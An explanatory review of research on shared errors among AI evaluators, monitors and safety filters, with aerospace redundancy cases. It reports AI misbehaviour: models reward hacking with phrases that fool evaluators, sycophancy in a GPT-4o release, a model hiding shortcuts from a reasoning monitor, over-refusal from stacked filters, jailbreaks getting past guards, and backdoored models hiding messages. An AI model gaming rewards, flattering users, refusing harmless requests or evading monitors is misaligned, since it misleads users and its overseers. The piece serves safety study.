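Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose three models score an answer 7, 8 and 9. Its true quality might be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or it might be 2, with errors of 5, 6 and 7. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside information about the answer's quality.

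Afrin and Shihab also calculated how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If *J* models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent models. (This ρ describes errors in scores, whereas the joint failure formula uses the correlation between yes-or-no failures.) In their tests, four models were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true number may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model. If that model is wrong about an answer, all four members of the ensemble appear to share an error.

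Finding a reliable outside standard was difficult. Two candidates from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems with known solutions. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. A single scoring model picked a correct answer for 7.2% of the problems on average, and using the mean score of five models raised this to 10%. Using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 10.8%, which is one more problem out of 120 and could easily be chance. The ensemble helped, but it still picked a wrong answer for most of the problems that had a correct one. The language model was very weak, so these percentages are poor evidence about current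 systems.

Penalizing disagreement can also suppress correct minority judgments. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a training method that discards the outputs on which AI judges disagree most, and warns that this could exclude cases where one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss.

### Longer training against four evaluators

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether an ensemble could withstand prolonged training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. They gave an evaluator model each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on the probability it assigned to "Yes". When the language model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching the result of training on the true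 answers.

When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". These phrases apparently made the evaluator more likely to approve wrong solutions.

Rentschler and Roberts then combined four evaluators from different families: the Qwen model itself, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again, because the language model had learned kinds of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. The combined reward was already fairly cautious, since it averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%, whereas a plain average would be about 75%. One of the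 four evaluators was the model in training, so the ensemble was not fully separate from the model it judged.

Giving the evaluators a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. When the researchers included the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. These answers are the outside information that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires. They are easy to supply for school mathematics but much harder to supply for an objective such as honesty, where people may not know the correct verdict.

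Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when AI judges share a doubt, the model they train learns to refuse, and that using a jury of judges does not fix this.

Accurate judges cannot make up for a flawed rubric, the list of criteria they score against. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes training in which AI judges scored medical answers against a rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred those from the model before this training for 78.4% of prompts. Adding more strong judges with the same rubric would probably not have helped.

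Work from 2026 has therefore confirmed the main finding of *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The more optimistic results of Coste and colleagues seem to depend on the models making different errors.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses redundancy among the models that write answers, rather than among the reward models that judge them. The method is meant to prevent harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir argue that an output is more trustworthy if several models could easily have produced it.

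The method uses *k* models, of which at least *s* should be safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. It works in rounds:

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write an output.
2. Ask every model how likely it was to write exactly that output.
3. Divide the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and accept the output with that probability.
4. If the output is rejected, start another round. After *R* rounds without an acceptance, abstain, which means giving no answer.

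Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models assign probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 to an ordinary output, the method accepts it with probability 0.009/0.010, or 90%. Now suppose the unsafe model writes an output with a hidden message. It assigns this output a probability of 0.03, while the safe models assign it 0.00001 and 0.00002. The method accepts this output about 0.15% of the time.

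The method guarantees that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. In any round, the chance of returning a particular output equals the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models give it, which cannot exceed the average among the *s* safest models. Adding this up over *R* rounds gives the limit. For example, if two safe models each produce an unsafe output once in a million tries and *R* is 10, the method does so at most once in 100,000 tries, whatever the third model does. The proof doesn't require a definition of "unsafe" or assume that the models fail independently, but if the safe models are less safe than people think, the guarantee is weaker to the same degree.

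The method is useful only if it does not abstain too often, which requires the models to overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if they behave identically and 0 if they never produce the same output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9^*R*. That is 35% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 50, but 50 rounds also allow five times as much risk as 10. This limit on abstention holds only if a majority of the models are safe.

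The main practical obstacle is a lack of overlap between the models' outputs. Two good models may often give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, but they will hardly ever write the same essay word for word. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the output, so the method could abstain almost every time on long text.

A test of consensus sampling on images used 30 prompts and three sources. Two sources were ordinary runs of the same image model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was deliberately easy. The two safe sources overlapped completely because they were the same model, and the third gave zero probability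 to the images the other two produced. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

Small leaks can add up over many uses. Kalai and colleagues show that an unsafe model can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of a secret per response, or four bits if *R* is 15. Each hidden card number took 67 bits, so at that rate an unsafe model would need at least 17 responses to leak one.

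*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that abstains less often. If no output passes after *R* rounds, it tosses a coin and either abstains or returns one of the outputs that came closest to passing. Such an output has failed the original test, so the original guarantee does not cover it.

Consensus sampling protects better against a backdoor in a single model than against jailbreaks. An attacker who plants a backdoor in one of three models gains little, because the other two give the harmful output a low probability. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, often works on many models at once. If all three models give the harmful output a high probability, consensus sampling will accept it.

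## Tests of whether AI monitors and safety filters miss the same things

Companies use AI models to grade other models' answers, watch their actions and screen the messages they receive. A checker that has the same blind spots as the model it checks will approve that model's mistakes. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much different models' mistakes overlap.

### Two measures of shared error

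*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, each question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The 71 models there agreed 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

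Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, but accurate models also tended to agree, even across companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that includes the questions models get right. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have:

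(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. The expected agreement assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and share a wrong answer on 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, the measure is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree.

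Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer key may have contributed, because accurate models would then all be marked wrong for giving the right answer.

More capable models can share fewer mistakes in total even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models each err on 20% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3. By the joint failure formula, both err on 8.8% of questions. If two better models each err on 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, both err on only 3.1%. However, when the first model in the better pair is wrong, the second is right only 38% of the time, compared with 56% in the weaker pair.

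Shared errors also distort the grades AI judges give. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. A wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had made the same mistake, so the judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to decide whether written answers from 39 models were correct. A large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Goel and colleagues did not show that similarity causes this leniency, but the correlation is a reason to avoid monitoring a model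 with a close relative.

### Nine judges worth two votes

A larger panel might make up for errors that any two judges share. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "a woman is playing the violin in the street" neither implies nor contradicts "a woman is earning money". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

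The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula that Afrin and Shihab applied to reward models, nine such judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. In three further tests, including one where the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But a developer needs a set of correct answers to find out which judge is best. Kohli also tried weighting some judges more than others, and the methods that worked reliably closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

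Unanimous judges were also wrong more often than independent judges would be. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli estimates that the figure would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent. All nine were wrong on another 22 pairs but did not all choose the same wrong answer. A person who reviewed every disagreement would find those 22 mistakes but not the 29 unanimous ones.

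Some of these mistakes are debatable because people often disagree about such sentences, but that does not explain most of the result. For pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent judges. In the chatbot test, which has fixed correct answers, the panel was worth 2.0. By the same formula, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so the AI judges seem to be more alike than people.

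It was hard to make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46. A smaller panel with only the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result: ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The average error correlation between different models was 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in their random training seed. Using different models therefore helped, but it did not make the judges' errors independent.

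### Questions that every model gets wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counts the questions that every model in a group gets wrong, which the average correlation between pairs of models does not show. If every model is wrong on 5% of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time.

Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot reveal this percentage for three or more models. A small example shows why. Here, models A, B and C answer four questions in two imagined cases:

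| Question | Models that fail in case 1 | Models that fail in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both cases, each model fails on two of the four questions and each pair fails together on one, so the correlations are identical. But the three models never all fail on the same question in case 1, while they all fail on question 1 in case 2.

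Which case is safer depends on how the system combines the verdicts. If the three models are monitors and any one of them can raise the alarm, case 1 is safer, because no danger gets past all three. If two monitors must agree to raise the alarm, case 2 is safer, because the majority is wrong on only one question, compared with three in case 1.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between all pairs of AI models predicted only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed.

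The question format also mattered. Hardly any graduate-level science questions stumped all 67 models in multiple-choice form, probably because a few models will guess correctly. When Chen asked the same questions without options, 12.7% of them stumped every model. A panel of five AI judges graded those answers, so errors they shared could have affected the figure.

Even when one model is right, a system has to recognise which one. In a test with 15 models and a mixture of questions, the best model answered 92.3% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Chen tried four programs that read each question and chose a model to answer it. The most successful closed about 9% of the gap between those two figures, which could have been chance, and two made the results worse. One program, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the best overall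 model every time.

### Choosing models for their differences

Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones and found that the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. To use such differences, a developer needs a way to find them, preferably without a large set of questions with known answers.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used file compression to measure how different two models' answers are. A compressor saves space by storing repeated patterns more briefly, so two answers that share many patterns take up little more space compressed together than one does alone. Suppose two answers take up 400 and 500 bytes when compressed separately. If they take up 600 bytes together, the distance between them is (600 − 400)/500 = 0.4. If they take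 up 850 bytes together, it is 0.9.

Two answers can also seem similar because they have the same length or use the same characters. Tieman and Markou therefore repeated the measurement with the characters scrambled, and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled text could explain. They applied this method to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks.

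Models whose answers were further apart in compression distance chose the same wrong answer less often. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes after controlling for compression distance.

From about 500,000 possible groups of five models, Tieman and Markou selected the 200 most diverse and compared them with equally capable groups. A group gave an answer only if at least three members agreed:

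| Result per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answer | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing group members for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten without requiring more models. When at least four members had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on the ones they answered.

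### When two models accept the same false claim

Nearly all these measurements require knowing the correct answers, which are usually unavailable when a monitor is in use. Gorbett and colleagues studied how much shared error researchers can detect without them. They had 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, judge whether claims from five datasets were true. If two models accept the same false claim, their agreement hides the error.

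Their consistency check uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The rate of shared misses is therefore at least the percentage of pairs on which this happens.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the check reveals six shared misses. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so they do not contradict themselves, and without the answers these cases look the same as correct verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about which claims are true, the verdicts alone cannot guarantee a higher minimum number of shared misses.

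The researchers read each model's judgment from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal signals. The models said "Yes" too readily, so the researchers adjusted the threshold to make both methods accept the same number of claims. Two models then made the same mistake on 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers and on 9.1% when judged by probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

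On the three harder datasets used for the check, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their answers were false, depending on the dataset. The check established that at least 2% to 11% were false. It revealed 30% to 78% of the shared misses when applied to the models' answers, but as little as 5% when applied to probes. The probes seldom contradicted themselves because they had learned from both claims in each pair. Training a monitor to be consistent could therefore hide its mistakes from this check without making it more accurate.

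Choosing a second monitor from a different model family made the monitors' errors less correlated but did not consistently reduce shared misses. With one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared misses rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Part of the explanation is that two families had only one model each. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the three families that had several models. They split the shared misses into those that independent errors would produce and those that correlation added:

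| Probe type and pairing | Expected if independent | Added by correlation | Total shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared misses, so reducing it somewhat has a small effect on the total, which a slight loss of accuracy can cancel. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a second monitor would therefore learn more by testing the particular pair than by checking who made the models.

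Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the false claims that both models had accepted. They trained a detector on the models' internal signals, which worked well on the kinds of claims it had learned from but much less well on new kinds. Using both models' signals was no better than using one model's. A simpler method was to review the claims that either probe was least certain about. Among the 10% of accepted claims that this method ranked as most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of accepted claims overall.

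All the claims came from fixed datasets. If a monitor judges claims written by another model, the two models' errors may be more correlated, because similar models may rate the same false claims as true.

### Three ways to ask whether filters fail together

Safety filters face people who are trying to get past them, which makes shared failure harder to define. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around a language model:

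- two filters that look for unusual text
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers
- two probes that read the main model's internal signals at different depths
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests
- a method that runs several altered copies of a message and follows the majority result

They point out that "do they fail together?" can mean three different things:

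1. Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past both safeguards, using a different wording for each?
2. Do both safeguards miss the same message?
3. How often does an attack succeed against all the safeguards working together?

Two filters can miss the same request without missing the same messages. An attacker might get a request for weapons instructions past each filter by wording it differently, even though each filter would catch the wording that got past the other.

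The main tests used 100 harmful requests and Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated attacks against each safeguard separately and recorded which requests succeeded. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation between the two records ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so the safeguards seem to share weaknesses.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack three times with no safeguard. The results of two such runs correlated at 0.62 on average, because some requests were consistently easier to get Vicuna to answer than others. The highest correlation for any pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above that average, well within the variation between the repeated runs. The researchers therefore could not distinguish any pair's shared failures from the level they would see without safeguards. Differences in how readily Vicuna answered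 each request explained about 71% of the correlation between the 15 pairs. In Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs, programs likewise fail together on inputs that are hard for all of them.

The test could not show whether similar safeguards share more failures than dissimilar ones do, so its result does not mean that the safeguards fail independently.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether seven safeguards missed the same messages by giving each the same 800 attack messages. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked anything. Two others blocked 7 and 30 messages, so four of the seven hardly changed what the model did. Comparing them with the unprotected model made this clear, since a safeguard that blocks nothing has the same record as no safeguard. The guard model blocked 786 messages.

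The guard model also did most of the work when the safeguards operated together. These are the results of 300 attempts against each arrangement:

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% |
| All seven | 2.3% |
| Best single safeguard apart from the guard model | 65% |
| The six others together | 57% |

The difference between the guard model alone and all seven safeguards is two attempts out of 300, which could easily be chance. The researchers also predicted how often requests would get past the other six safeguards combined, by counting the requests that had got past every one of the six in separate tests. The prediction was 47%, so testing the safeguards one at a time made the combination look better than it was.

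The guard model was much weaker against a second type of attack, which succeeded 19% of the time. This attack involved trying far fewer messages and did worse than the first against every other safeguard. A company that had tested only the first attack would have overestimated its guard model's protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023. It refused so many requests that too few attacks succeeded to compare the pairs usefully. Both models are far behind current ones, so the success rates are weak evidence about the filters that companies use today. Shared failures will also be harder to measure in good filters, because they leave few failures to compare.

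### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Developers can also combine techniques that shape a model's objective. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which of these techniques could fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques. Two train a model on feedback, either from people or from another AI system. The others are:

- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
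- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find internal signals linked to traits such as honesty, and change them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined result.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

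They then considered seven conditions that might defeat each technique:

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
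| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong generalization share almost all their weaknesses, because each adjusts a model already trained on a large amount of text according to someone's judgments. If the model has learned to fake good behavior, or if the judge cannot recognize a bad answer, adding another of these methods may not help. These three methods are also the cheapest to add to current training. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI have fewer of these weaknesses but would cost much more,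 so competing companies may avoid them.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Of the conditions in the table, only a failure of good behavior to carry over from training could clearly defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works for training a leading model.

The table is based on argument, and some entries are open to dispute. For example, Dung and Mai's own table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they acknowledge in their discussion that AI systems working on separate subtasks might deceive and collude. The table also gives no probabilities. Two techniques that share a failure condition may still fail at different times, and sharing one matters little if the condition is very unlikely. Techniques that work differently may also fail in the same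 way, just as models from different families shared nearly as many misses as models from the same family.

### Why correlated layers can still help

A second check helps if it catches anything the first misses, so two checks with correlated failures can still be better than one. Alotaibi and Ahmed make this point, and their six weaker safeguards together let through fewer attacks than the best of the six did alone. However, none of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member.

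Gorbett and colleagues' results also support adding a second check. On average, when the more accurate of two probes made a mistake, the other disagreed with it about 40% of the time. A person who reviewed every disagreement could correct many of those mistakes.

Kohli's panel would be more useful for flagging cases for human review than it was in a majority vote. If a person had correctly settled every case in which the nine judges disagreed, only the 29 unanimous mistakes would have remained. That is an error rate of 2.9% of the sentence pairs, compared with 28% for the best single judge. But the person would have had to review 68% of the pairs, which would be impractical for a monitor that reads millions of messages.

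Combining layers that can each block a message can also make a system refuse more harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards on 100 harmless requests. The unprotected Vicuna model refused eight. With all seven safeguards in place, the system refused 83, including 23 that it had answered when each safeguard worked alone.

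## Case reports from aircraft, rockets and AI training

Aerospace engineers relied on redundancy long before AI developers did. After an accident, investigators can often reconstruct what each redundant unit did. AI companies have also published accounts of their own mistakes, usually in less detail.

### Ariane 5: the backup failed first

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was running as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

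The software in both units tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The number was too large, and the code had no protection against that error. The specification required a unit to report a failure and shut down its processor after any such error, so both did. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

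The code came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. It aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause a conversion error, and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, believing that those values had physical limits or a large safety margin.

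Both units therefore did what their specification required, and a third identical unit would have shut down too. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Turning a unit off and using the backup makes sense when a chip breaks, but here that rule turned off two units with nothing physically wrong with them. A backup with separately written software might have survived, since another team could have chosen to protect the conversion. But that team would probably have worked from the same specification, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it.

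The European Space Agency planned to change its software and testing rather than add more units. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the changes, such as turning off the alignment code after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault. The agency also wanted "deliberate redundancy between successive tests". Before the accident, each level of testing was supposed to check only what earlier levels could not. The tests of the unit itself left out the new trajectory, and the simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the real units. Either test could have exposed the error if engineers had designed it to overlap with the other.

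### Qantas flight 72: one faulty unit out of three

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the accident to one of three units that supply the flight computers with data such as airspeed. The faulty unit sometimes labelled one measurement as another, for example an altitude as an angle. The other two units worked normally.

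The aircraft had enough units to outvote the faulty one. For most measurements, the flight computers used the median of the three values, which ignores a single wrong value however large it is. They handled angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air) differently, because Airbus's engineers had recognized that its three sensors were not fully independent. Two sat close together on the right side of the aircraft, and the third was on the left. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two on the right could both be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one.

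They therefore used the average of one sensor from each side and added several checks, which the ATSB describes in detail:

1. If either value was too far from the median of all three, the computer kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a value stayed wrong for more than one second, the computer ignored the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, the computer accepted the current average once without comparing it with the median.

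These rules handled a single error, whether brief or lasting, but failed if a unit produced two brief errors and the second was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. In one recorded spike, the angle jumped from 2.1 to 50.6 degrees. Averaging that with a correct reading of 2.1 gives about 26 degrees, which would make the computer respond as though the aircraft were about to stall. The median would still have been 2.1. Averaging was a precaution against two sensors failing together, but it made the aircraft more vulnerable to one sensor failing in an unusual pattern.

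Each flight computer also contained two separate channels that did the same calculations and compared the results. Different teams had written their software from the same specification, so the comparison could catch a programming mistake by one team. But the weakness was in the specified method for processing the angle, so two programs that implemented it correctly would both accept the second spike. Airbus later redesigned the method.

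### The Airbus A320 recall

On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of many A320-family aircraft. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that the warning followed an incident on a JetBlue flight. The aircraft had briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. In an emergency directive, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency identified a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributing factor. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, of which fewer than 100 still needed modification.

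Radiation usually affects one chip at a time, so redundancy should handle it easily, and the A320 has two of these computers. But a weakness in 6,000 aircraft must be in something they share. Most of them went back to an earlier version of the software, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. This suggests that the newer software was worse at handling corrupted data. Neither of Airbus's announcements explains how the corrupted data got past the aircraft's other protections, so this case is weaker evidence than the other two about why redundancy failed. It does show the value of keeping an older version from before the problem.

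### Training mistakes that every copy would share

In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that a code change reversed the sign of the reward, which combined a score for the text with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Reversing the whole reward would normally produce gibberish, because the model would be rewarded for drifting. But the same bug also reversed the penalty separately, which restored it and kept the text fluent.

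The model learned to write fluent text that would get the lowest possible score. Because the instructions had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

Running the same code on a second cluster would have produced the same kind of model, and copies of the finished weights would all have matched. An ensemble of reward models would not have helped either, because the scores correctly identified bad text and the code then used them the wrong way round. As with von Neumann's final voter, an error in the last step was enough to make the result wrong.

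The people rating the text could have noticed that something was wrong, but they could not stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving raters a way to stop it, modelled on the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt a production line. The raters would have been a useful second check because they judged the text without relying on the faulty code.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

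Every server had the same weights, so comparing their answers would have shown nothing unusual. OpenAI did have several other checks before release:

- Its standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

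The user trial was not a very independent check, because it measured user approval, which training had also rewarded. If people tend to like flattery, both would favor it. The expert testers judged something different, and they were the ones who noticed a problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A majority vote among the three checks would have led to the same decision.

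OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and restored the previous version. As with the A320, the useful copy was an older one, but a company can restore an older version only after it recognizes that the new one is wrong.

A mistake at Google corrupted the evidence that a monitor relies on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not work otherwise. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

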